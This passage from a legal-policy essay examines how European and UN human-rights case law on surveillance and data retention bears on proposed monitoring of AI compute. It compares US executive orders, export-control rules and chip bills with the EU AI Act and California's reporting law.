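States have fared worse in newer cases where companies had to store records of what people do. Russia required the messaging service Telegram to keep data about its users' communications for one year and the contents for six months, according to EU Law Analysis (2024). In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. The court objected to the retention of everyone's communications, the security services' direct access without adequate safeguards, and a duty to decrypt messages, in a passage reprinted in *European Court of Human Rights* on the blog flyingpenguin. Two days later, the court ruled against Slovenia in *Škoberne*, which also concerned stored communications data, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

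In May 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland in a case brought by five Polish nationals. They had challenged laws on secret surveillance and on the storage of telephone, postal and internet data for possible future use by the authorities. The court found three violations, according to its press release, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024). Poland's data-protection authority, UODO, later complained that Polish courts still approved police surveillance without giving reasons. Approval by an independent body may therefore not be enough, and a tribunal that approves compute monitoring should have to explain its approvals.

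These rulings apply most directly to a law that would require cloud companies to keep usage logs in case a regulator needs them later, which would have the same structure as the Polish law. A live feed from data centres to a security agency would come close to the direct access that the court condemned in the Russian case, though power readings reveal far less than private messages.

### The EU Court's graded approach

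The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets the EU Charter, has developed a more explicit scale. The more a set of records reveals about people, the more serious the reason must be for collecting it from everyone. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the court held that access to the identities of SIM-card owners was not a serious interference because the data did not "allow precise conclusions to be drawn" about their private lives. The Strasbourg judges quoted this reasoning in *Breyer*.

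*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned laws that made telephone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data. The EU Court allowed a state to order this general retention only if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state may renew it while the threat continues, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and issue a binding decision. To fight serious crime, the state may order only targeted retention of these data, for instance in particular places or for particular groups of people. The state needs weaker reasons to require retention of less revealing data. It may have everyone's IP addresses kept for a limited period to fight serious crime, and data on everyone's civil identity kept to fight ordinary crime.

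Because a threat can be "foreseeable" rather than present, a government could cite AI catastrophe to justify monitoring without waiting for an attack or an accident. But the EU Court separated threats to national security from the general risk of serious disturbances that every state always faces, and in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022) it refused to treat even very serious crime as a threat to national security. A government that said only that advanced AI might one day kill many people would be describing something close to a permanent risk. It would have a stronger case with a dated assessment that named a particular capability, explained why the next models might have it and showed what the telemetry would reveal about it. It would have to repeat that assessment at each renewal.

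The court applied similar logic to air travel in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge to the collection of airline passengers' booking data. EU countries may collect these data on all flights within the Union only when they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat, and again only for a limited and reviewable time. Otherwise they must limit collection to particular routes or airports. The court also barred states from keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep only the data of people whom objective evidence connects with a risk of terrorism or serious crime.

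The passenger ruling also covered booking data, which are commercial records and not messages between people, so a cloud provider's customers would not lose protection merely because renting chips is not communication. The court barred authorities from using self-learning systems that change their own screening criteria without human review, and it required a person to check every automated match. A regulator monitoring compute telemetry would probably have to set its flagging rules in advance and could not let a model revise them on its own.

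In 2024, the EU Court relaxed its approach to IP addresses in a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, which concerned French authorities' use of them to identify people who shared copyrighted files. The Court accepted general retention for this modest purpose if companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that officials could not reconstruct anyone's private life. Rojszczak (2024) considers the ruling a necessary complement to the earlier cases and a guide to designing retention laws, though some commentators saw it as a break with those cases.

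Compute providers could replace account numbers with codes before sending telemetry, and keep the key themselves. A regulator that found a suspicious job would then have to justify asking for the customer's name. This design might lower the justification the EU Court requires for collecting telemetry, from a national-security threat to something much less serious. It would protect small customers better than large ones, because only a handful of companies can run the biggest jobs and an analyst could guess which one was responsible.

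### If a court sees ordinary business regulation

All these cases concern people who talk, travel or send messages, whereas the largest training runs belong to a few wealthy companies. A government defending compute monitoring would argue that the courts' reasons for imposing strict safeguards do not apply here. The law must protect people under secret surveillance in advance because they cannot object to what they do not know about, but a developer that files its own report knows what the state has learned and has lawyers who can challenge the demand. The government would also argue that a data centre's power consumption reveals little about anyone's private life.

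This argument is strong for reports that developers make about their own training runs, and a court may well accept it. To the extent that companies can claim the right at all, the state would still need a clear law, a legitimate aim and a proportionate demand. It would also have to protect trade secrets. But it could drop the independent approval of each operation and the special rules for searching by name, and rely on ordinary appeals to the courts. It would not have to prove a threat to national security, so evidence that the reports help officials supervise a hazardous industry might be enough.

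The argument for treating compute monitoring as regulation is weaker for the monthly telemetry file, because the cloud provider reports on its customers rather than on itself. Telephone companies and airlines are businesses too, but both European courts focused on the customers in their records. If the file covered only jobs above 10^26 FLOP, nearly every customer in it would be a large company, and calling it regulation would be reasonably accurate. If the threshold were 10^23 FLOP, the file would include small research groups whose members the regulator could identify, and some of them might have good reason to keep their research topics private.

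How the monitoring is classified would also depend on who has access to the data. A safety regulator that shares telemetry with an intelligence agency gives the agency data it could otherwise have obtained only under surveillance law. A legislature that wants the lighter standard would therefore have to deny intelligence agencies access. If it wants them to have access, it would be safer to write all eight criteria into the statute from the start.

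## Court rulings on whether companies and foreign users hold the right

Compute monitoring would mostly produce records about companies, and many of the customers live outside the country that collects the records. Before a court can apply the safeguards from the European surveillance cases, it has to decide whether the complainant has a right to privacy and whether that country is obliged to respect it. The answers vary widely between treaties.

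### Companies under the European Convention

In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the Strasbourg court began applying Article 8 to business, even though the terms "private life", "home" and "correspondence" seem to apply only to people. The authorities had searched a lawyer's office to find out who had sent an insulting letter to a judge. The court reasoned that people form many of their relationships at work, and that a professional's private life can be hard to separate from their business. But it added that states might be entitled to interfere more with business premises than with homes.

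Ten years later, in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court extended the protection to companies themselves. It ruled in favor of road-building firms after French competition inspectors entered their offices and took documents without a judge's warrant.

*Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013) is closer to compute monitoring because it concerned data. Norwegian tax officials demanded a copy of an entire server that three companies shared, including files with no bearing on tax. The court accepted that this interfered with the companies' rights but ruled against them by five votes to two. It gave Norway more discretion because the measure was aimed at companies. It also relied on safeguards that let the companies complain immediately, kept the copy sealed in the meantime, and required officials to delete it after the audit.

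Italy later lost a case because it lacked safeguards like Norway's. In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), twelve companies and one sole trader complained to the European Court of Human Rights about tax inspections. The local head of the tax authority or the revenue police had authorised each inspection, sometimes only because the company had declared a low income or had not been audited for several years. Officers could ask for any document they thought relevant. They copied one company's server data and the identity papers of another's employees. A company that refused to produce a document could not later use it as evidence, and it risked a penalty if the law required it to keep that document.

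The court found a violation because Italian law gave officials unfettered discretion over the scope of an inspection and offered no effective judicial review afterwards. The interference was therefore not "in accordance with the law", and Italy's need to collect taxes could not justify it. The court called the problem systemic and told Italy to write specific rules. Italy amended its law later that year, but Rovagnati (2025), in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU*, argues that the amendment does not comply with the judgment.

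*Italgomme* concerned tax inspections, which are an ordinary form of regulation, so a government gains less by calling compute monitoring business regulation. A statute that let officials visit a developer and take "any information relevant to AI safety" would probably fail in the same way, however serious the danger. A statute should specify which records officials can demand and on what grounds, and it should let the company go to a judge afterwards. The case is weaker authority on a short form submitted to the regulator, because nobody enters the developer's premises and a planned FLOP total is hardly correspondence.

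### The Covenant and the EU Charter

The UN Human Rights Committee explained in *General Comment 31* (2004) that only individuals, not companies, hold rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although a person may complain that a measure against a company also violated their own rights. A frontier developer therefore cannot invoke Article 17, which protects privacy, but one of its researchers might.

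The EU Court takes a middle position. *Schecke* (2010) concerned the online publication of the names of people and firms that received farm subsidies. The Court held that a legal person can rely on the Charter's protection of privacy and personal data only if its official name identifies a human being. The partnership in the case, Volker und Markus Schecke, qualified. Under that rule, whether a start-up can claim this protection depends on whether it is named after a person, such as its founder.

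In two joined cases from Luxembourg in 2020, the EU Court held that the recipient of an order to hand over information must be able to challenge it in court, because EU law protects companies as well as people against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention in their private activities. Luxembourg's tax authority had ordered a company and a bank to provide information about a Spanish resident at Spain's request, and national law allowed nobody to challenge such an order in court. The Court held that the taxpayer and the other people named in the records did not need a right to challenge the order directly, because the taxpayer could dispute any later tax decision and the others could sue if the order had infringed their rights.

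A cloud provider in the EU could therefore contest a regulator's demand for a customer's file, while the customer might be unable to contest it until the regulator had used the file. This leaves customers poorly protected, because the provider may see little reason to spend money defending someone else's privacy and the customer may never learn of the demand. A compute statute could fix this by requiring the regulator to notify the customer, while allowing a delay if notice would compromise an investigation.

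### Three renters of compute

Suppose that a regulator in an EU country demands a provider's records on a frontier developer, a five-person start-up and a lone researcher.

A frontier AI developer can invoke Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so it is entitled to a clear law and a court that can review the surveillance demand. Courts will probably give it little protection beyond that, because it mainly wants to protect its trade secrets, which other areas of law cover.

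The start-up has the same formal rights as the developer, but its records are effectively records of five people. A log of one account's late-night jobs on a particular dataset may reveal exactly who was working and on what. The five could therefore complain in their own names, including under the Covenant and the Charter, even where the company could not.

People keep those individual rights when they run a business. In *Edilsud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Ferreri v. Italy* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered a search of a company registered at its sole owner's home. Revenue police searched the whole house, including the bedrooms and bathrooms, and two cars. A public prosecutor had authorised the search. Italian law would have required him to give reasons for searching an ordinary home, but not one that was also business premises. The court found that the search violated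 the rights of both the company and its owner, and awarded them €7,600 jointly.

The lone researcher is an individual under all three texts and has the strongest claim. *Edilsud* suggests that the researcher keeps this claim when renting chips through a one-person company, although that case concerned the search of a house, which is much more intrusive than checking a billing record. A legislature that wants a lighter regime for businesses should therefore not base it on legal form. A minimum number of staff, or a very high compute threshold, would better separate companies from individuals who happen to have registered one.

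### Employees and end users in a company's records

Even the largest developer's records contain information about individuals, such as the key staff in Ansari's customer file. These people keep their rights when they work for a company.

The *Bernh Larsen* server held employees' private emails. None of the employees had complained, so the court did not decide whether Norway had interfered with their private lives, but it took into account the companies' legitimate interest in protecting their staff. A developer can probably make the same argument against a demand for its personnel data, and this argument is stronger than one based on the company's own commercial privacy.

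End users have even more at stake, because a chatbot company's server logs may hold millions of people's questions about their health, work or politics. If a regulator can demand those logs, the measure is surveillance of the users, even if the order is addressed to the company, and the state would need the minimum safeguards that the European Court of Human Rights requires for surveillance. The simplest solution is for the statute to bar the regulator from obtaining end-user data.

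### Users in other countries

Convention states must protect everyone "within their jurisdiction", which normally means everyone on their territory. The Covenant refers to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The UN Human Rights Committee reads this as covering anyone within a state's power or effective control, even abroad. The United States has maintained since 1995 that a person must meet both conditions, and that it therefore owes nothing under the Covenant to people outside its territory. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, concluded in an internal memo in 2010 that the text did not require this reading, but the government kept its position.

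Neither treaty's wording fits surveillance well, because a state can now examine a person's records without controlling the person or the place where they live. OHCHR argues that a state still has Covenant duties if it controls the communications infrastructure or regulates the company that holds the data. This argument suits compute monitoring well, since the United States has considerable power over a company that rents chips to an engineer in Nairobi, even though it has none over the engineer. However, no court that can bind the US government has accepted the argument.

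In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), an American living in Florida and an Italian living in Berlin suspected that British agencies had intercepted their messages. Britain's complaints tribunal had refused to examine their cases because the men were outside the country. The Strasbourg court held that the interference happened in Britain, where the agencies intercepted, searched and used the messages, and compared this to searching someone's house while they are abroad. It found for both men because it had already ruled against the same interception regime in *Big Brother Watch*.

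Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that German authorities must respect the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press wherever they act. Journalists, most of them living abroad, had challenged a law that let the foreign intelligence service monitor communications between foreigners outside Germany. The court rejected the government's argument that the constitution did not protect foreigners abroad. It required much tighter limits and independent oversight but did not ban the surveillance, and it gave parliament until the end of 2021 to change the law.

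The ruling does not protect companies from outside the EU, which matters for compute surveillance. Under the German constitution, only domestic legal persons can claim basic rights, but the courts have extended this to companies from other EU countries. A Kenyan company therefore could not rely on the ruling, though its staff could still complain about surveillance of their own communications. The Convention has no such limit, so a company from any country can bring a case in Strasbourg if a member state has interfered with its rights.

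These judgments mean that a European regulator could not treat foreign customers as having no rights. If officials in Berlin or London examined a customer's file, where the customer lived should make little difference. It is less certain that these rights apply when a European cloud company collects records at its data centre in Asia and no official looks at them, because *Wieder* relied on acts that took place in Britain.

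### American measures aimed at foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department took comments until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed one of the two orders behind the proposal but left the other, a 2021 order on cyber attacks, in place.

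The proposal would have required American customers to do little more than show that they were American. This makes sense if the aim is to keep hostile states away from American chips, but it makes much less sense if the aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a reckless training run is no safer when an American company conducts it. A government that cited catastrophic risk would have to explain why it was checking only foreigners.

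The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control the use of American chips over a network as it already controls their export. For nearly twenty years, the department had not treated cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would cover access by any "foreign person" if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so in principle it could apply to a student in Toronto as well as a Chinese military supplier.

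The bill requires the Secretary to tell two congressional committees which national-security risk a planned regulation addresses, how it does so, and how it may affect the US economy. This is a fair start on the human-rights test because it covers the regulation's aim and suitability. But the Secretary need not report on privacy or less intrusive alternatives, and the committees have no veto. The bill adds no limit on the use of customer records and no complaint procedure for foreign customers.

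By early December 2026, the Senate had not passed the bill. However, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which contains similar provisions against Chinese firms, to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a revised text that would permanently ban China from remotely accessing the most advanced chips. A permanent ban would be hard to reconcile with the European rule that a state must periodically show that the threat still exists. If the defence bill fails, both proposals lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

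Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises all of the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

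The rule also brings back customer checks, this time through chip exporters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people connected with the restricted countries own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation.

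According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Checking a customer's ownership is a sensible way to pursue that specific aim. The rule does not depend on any claim about AI catastrophe, so evidence of catastrophic risk could not by itself justify it or show how long it should last.

### A Kenyan firm renting chips in Malaysia

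Suppose a firm in Nairobi with twelve employees rents 64 chips from an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia to train a Swahili speech model. Kenya is not under a US arms embargo and 64 chips is far below the threshold, so the American rule does not restrict anything the firm has done.

The cloud company will probably check the firm anyway. It cannot tell whether a customer has a Chinese parent without asking, and capacity across linked data centres may count towards the same total. It therefore asks for ownership records, which name the firm's founders and investors. The cloud company's chip supplier may want evidence of these checks before the next shipment, and BIS could in turn ask the supplier for its records. Most chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries also now need a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send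 BIS monthly reports. These contain detailed product information, according to WilmerHale, so they would not normally identify the Kenyan firm.

The United States is mainly responsible for any interference, because its rule gives the companies a strong reason to collect and pass on the information. The Strasbourg court would probably reject a US objection that the rule regulates exporters and that private companies choose what to ask their customers, since it treated Germany's SIM-card law as an interference even though telephone companies held the records. Malaysia plays a smaller part. Its trade minister has announced that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, but such totals reveal almost nothing about one small customer.

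Kenya, Malaysia and the United States are not parties to the European Convention, and only Kenya and the United States are parties to the Covenant. As a company, the firm has no rights under the Covenant. Its founders do, but the United States denies that it owes them any duty while they are in Nairobi. Their best reply is OHCHR's argument that a state owes duties to people whose data is held by a company it has the power to regulate. They could also argue, following *Wieder*, that an official who read their file in Washington would be acting on American territory, but that judgment has no force in the United States.

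Even if the founders are right, they have nowhere to enforce the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have joined an optional protocol, and none of these three states has. The founders have little more recourse in American courts. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a foreigner's property abroad, and the export-control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual form of judicial review. The Privacy Act covers American citizens and permanent residents, and Congress has extended parts of it only to citizens of designated countries, mostly in Europe.

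The founders would have more recourse against the cloud company. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, so the founders could ask the data commissioner to make the company explain what it collected and correct any mistakes. The commissioner might struggle to enforce an order against a company with no office in Kenya, and could not make BIS delete anything. If the cloud company wrongly decided that the founders' firm had a Chinese parent and closed the firm's account, the firm's only practical option might be to sue under a contract that the cloud company drafted.

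If the firm rented the same chips in Frankfurt and a German regulator demanded the same file, both the firm and its founders could challenge the demand in the German courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights. Congress could narrow this difference fairly easily, without the United States changing its reading of the Covenant. It could limit the use of customer records to enforcing chip controls, set a deadline for deleting them, and let a foreign customer challenge a mistaken finding about its ownership before an independent reviewer.

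## Reporting duties made by executive action and the requirement of clear law

An executive agency made the American rule that could affect the Kenyan firm, and it may not have had the power to make every part of that rule. There were similar doubts about Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order behind the main American attempt at compute reporting. Under human-rights law, a weak legal basis can decide a case by itself, as it did in *Italgomme*, however serious the danger.

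### What counts as law

The Strasbourg court defined "law" in *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979), after English courts stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused birth defects. The newspaper argued that the law of contempt, which judges had developed case by case, was too vague to count as law. The court replied that a law must be accessible enough for people to find out which rules apply to them, and precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with a lawyer's help if necessary. Contempt law met this standard, but the newspaper still won because the ban was not necessary.

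*Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) applied the definition to secret surveillance. James Malone, an antiques dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned that the police had tapped his telephone. The court accepted that the law need not let a suspect predict when the police will listen, because he would change his behaviour. But the law must make clear to the public in what circumstances officials may listen and must limit their discretion. Britain lost because nobody could say with confidence which parts of its tapping practice were legal rules and which were choices that ministers could reverse.

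Malone also complained about the metering of his calls. The Post Office, which ran the telephone network, gave such records to the police when asked, and no law forbade or regulated this. The court found a violation there too. This matters for compute monitoring because AI companies often give governments information under voluntary agreements. Such an agreement may be acceptable when a company shares its own secrets, but it is much harder to defend when the company shares its customers' records.

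Rules made by officials can count as law. In *Barthold v. Germany* (1985), the court accepted even a veterinary association's rules of professional conduct, because the legislature had delegated the power to make them. In *Silver v. the United Kingdom* (1983), it held that internal instructions on censoring prisoners' letters did not have the force of law, although they could make a published rule more foreseeable if prisoners knew about them. So a regulator's rule should qualify if the regulator publishes it, the legislature granted the power to make it, and the statute and the rule together limit what officials can do.

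The 2013 principles are stricter and call for a public act of the legislature. The relevant text for the United States is the Covenant, which OHCHR interprets much as the Strasbourg court interprets the Convention. OHCHR also does not accept secret rules or secret interpretations as law.

### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

An American president can order a private company to report information only under a power granted by Congress or the Constitution. For Executive Order 14110, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand from "any person" the reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act.

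The order covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. They had to describe their plans and security measures, say who owned the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and hand over the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in late January 2024 that the test reports were about to begin. The government does not appear to have published an account of what it received, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were useful.

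In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning the order into a permanent regulation. Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter of any covered activity they had begun or planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

Critics argued that nobody reading a 1950 mobilisation law could have foreseen this use of it. Section 705 supports the rest of the act, which is about whether American industry can supply the country's defence. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons concern a product's dangers, which safety legislation normally covers. The proposal also had no end date, unlike an occasional survey. American courts might have been sympathetic to these objections, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear permission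 from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance.

Defenders could point to the text of section 705, which covers any person and any necessary report. Congress had also confirmed that the section allows studies of whether the industrial base can support national defence, and the Commerce Department had used it for decades to make companies in sectors such as shipbuilding and semiconductors complete detailed surveys. The department argued that the armed forces would depend on advanced AI, so the government needed to know who was building it and whether it was reliable. A quarterly form for 15 companies is a much smaller step than the restructuring of the power industry at issue in *West Virginia*.

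The defence is convincing for computing clusters, which are plainly industrial capacity. It is weaker for safety tests, especially if the government was really concerned about the public rather than the army's suppliers.

The Strasbourg test might have led to a different objection. A developer could not have learned from the 1950 act alone that it had to report a training run, but the order and the proposed rule specified exactly when the duty applied. Because the court reads a statute and its published rules together, foreseeability was probably adequate. The limits on discretion were poor, however, because the Secretary of Commerce could redefine which models and clusters were covered, and the proposed list of questions ended with a general category for other information about safety, reliability or national-security risks. Section 705 does contain one useful limit, which requires officials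 to establish first that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

No court ruled on any of this. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalised its proposal. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) recounts. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months and ended without a vote in Congress or any finding that the danger had passed.

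### Executive action in 2026

The Trump administration later became more worried about AI, mainly because of models that could find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June 2026, the president signed an order asking developers to give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. An early draft would have made this compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed version is voluntary, and Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, notes that it disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing or advance approval. The disclaimer does not cover reporting, so a later reporting duty would not contradict it.

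Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that officials use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models the June order covers. Keeping the test secret makes sense because publishing it would help attackers. But if the scheme became compulsory, a developer could not tell from public sources whether it had a legal duty. A FLOP threshold is a cruder measure of danger than a test of abilities, but it fits the legality requirement much better. A government could use both by setting a public compute threshold for the duty to report and then applying the secret test to the models reported.

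In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord, also voluntary, on internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The president then created a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is due to report around the start of February 2027 and is expected to examine how companies report AI incidents and what the government could do under existing powers (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). Its review of those powers could easily lead back to section 705. As of early December 2026, however, no executive measure appears to require an American developer to report a training run.

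The new compulsory duties come from the November remote-access rule, which shows that a law can be unclear even when its threshold is precise. BIS had apparently thought it needed new powers from Congress when it supported the Remote Access Security Act, according to WilmerHale, but it went ahead without them.

BIS also says its 2023 rules already prohibited renting restricted chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that those rules never expressly mentioned such services, and that many companies will be surprised to learn they have been breaking the law for three years. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, that the older requirement applies when, for example, a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre's computing power. Even on that reading, BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report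 themselves. The *Sunday Times* standard exists to prevent this kind of surprise, which a company could hardly have foreseen if it relied on the government's earlier advice that export controls did not cover cloud computing.

The position is better for future conduct because the rule is now public and has a numerical threshold. But WilmerHale notes that data centres already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, and that BIS does not define "significant". BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Lawyers disagree about who must file the monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned data centres in five countries. WilmerHale thinks the supplier must file them, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the duty to the company receiving the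 chips. BIS could settle this in a sentence when it revises the rule after public comments close in January 2027.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon create a monitoring duty itself. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill that month, but the Senate had just failed to open debate on its own version (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

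The chip measures stayed in the defence bill through the negotiations that followed. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve their inclusion, according to Eastland. Its sources said the three bills had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. The negotiators had not released that text, so the committee's version is the best available guide to it.

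*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the Act's main clauses. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it. The Secretary chooses the mechanism, which could be software, a hardware feature or a periodic inspection. By the same deadline, the Secretary must make a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries, or when there are signs of tampering. The Commerce Department may also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

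The committee's text gives the department more time and freedom than the original bill of May 2025, which set the first two deadlines at 180 days. The department now has two years to study stronger mechanisms and may then require them within another two years, whereas the original bill obliged it to require them. Rehman, who has no legal training and wants a tougher act, objects to the delays and to inspections that companies could anticipate.

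A statute that allows either a yearly stock count or a continuous location signal raises a different problem under the legality test, because the operator of a foreign data centre cannot tell from it how closely the United States will monitor the site. The later rule could fix this, as *Barthold* suggests, if the Commerce Department publishes it and the statute sets firm limits. The optional register needs such limits most. Rehman would make it compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future AI treaty, but Congress is considering the bill as a way to stop smuggling. If Congress also wants to use the register for treaties, the statute should state that purpose and name the countries or bodies that may see the data.

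According to Eastland, Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, announced in late November 2026 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for American government audits. The arrangement resembles the metering in *Malone*, because a company passes on records under rules that no legislature wrote. Chip locations are far less personal than telephone numbers, so a court might see no interference. If the software also reported what customers were running, the arrangement would be much harder to justify without a statute.

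### Duties enacted by legislatures

The European Union and California already have reporting laws for frontier developers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. When it does so, it can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law addresses. California's 2025 law requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

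| Instrument | Who is covered | What they report | Who may see it | For how long | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security, test results; cluster location and power | Commerce Department, with few limits on sharing inside government | No end date; revoked after 15 months | Secretary of Commerce; any president |
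| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centres | Customer ownership checks, kept on file; monthly product reports | BIS; exporters hold the checks | No end date; general export rules require records for five years | BIS, partly by letter to one company |
| Chip Security Act, committee text | Those who export or hold advanced chips abroad | Unconfirmed locations and tampering | BIS; optional central register | Duty begins within a year of enactment | Congress; Commerce Department chooses the mechanism |
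| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model; technical documents on request | European Commission, under a duty of confidentiality | No end date; periodic reviews | EU legislature; Commission can adjust the threshold |
| California's 2025 law | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Safety incidents; risk summaries from the largest | State emergency office, which may share with other authorities | No end date | State legislature, with yearly advice from officials |

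The EU law handles changing technology better than the American order did. The Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. California leaves the decision to its legislature, which is slower but gives developers more certainty. Either method would satisfy the legality test more easily than letting one official change the threshold.

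Supporters of tighter American chip controls also value legislation because it lasts. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the pending chip bills would stop a future president from trading restrictions away. Under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, a president could not trade away the duty to have some mechanism, but a reluctant administration could choose the weakest one available. That bill would be more durable than Executive Order 14110, which was revoked in a day, but it is less clear about what companies must report.

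Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal AI safety bill, in June 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to cover AI systems that help build new models, but Obernolte has not agreed to her changes (Lau and colleagues). Like the chip bills, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

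The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under *Malone*, the statute would have to describe that risk closely enough to limit the Secretary's discretion. It could name the model abilities that would count, such as substantial help in making a pathogen, and require the Secretary to give written reasons that a court can review.

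## Official reviews of whether bulk surveillance worked

Human-rights law allows interference with rights because of the good it does, so a monitoring law that achieves nothing cannot be necessary, however clear the law or grave the danger. American telephone surveillance did some good, but it mostly gave officials information they could have obtained by less intrusive means.

Under OHCHR's 2014 report, authorities that want to limit the right to privacy must prove that the measure works, which makes sense because they hold the evidence. European judges ask for less proof when the intrusion is slight, as they did with Germany's SIM-card register in *Breyer*. A government that wanted monthly telemetry on every large computing job should expect to prove more than Germany did.

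### The telephone-records programme

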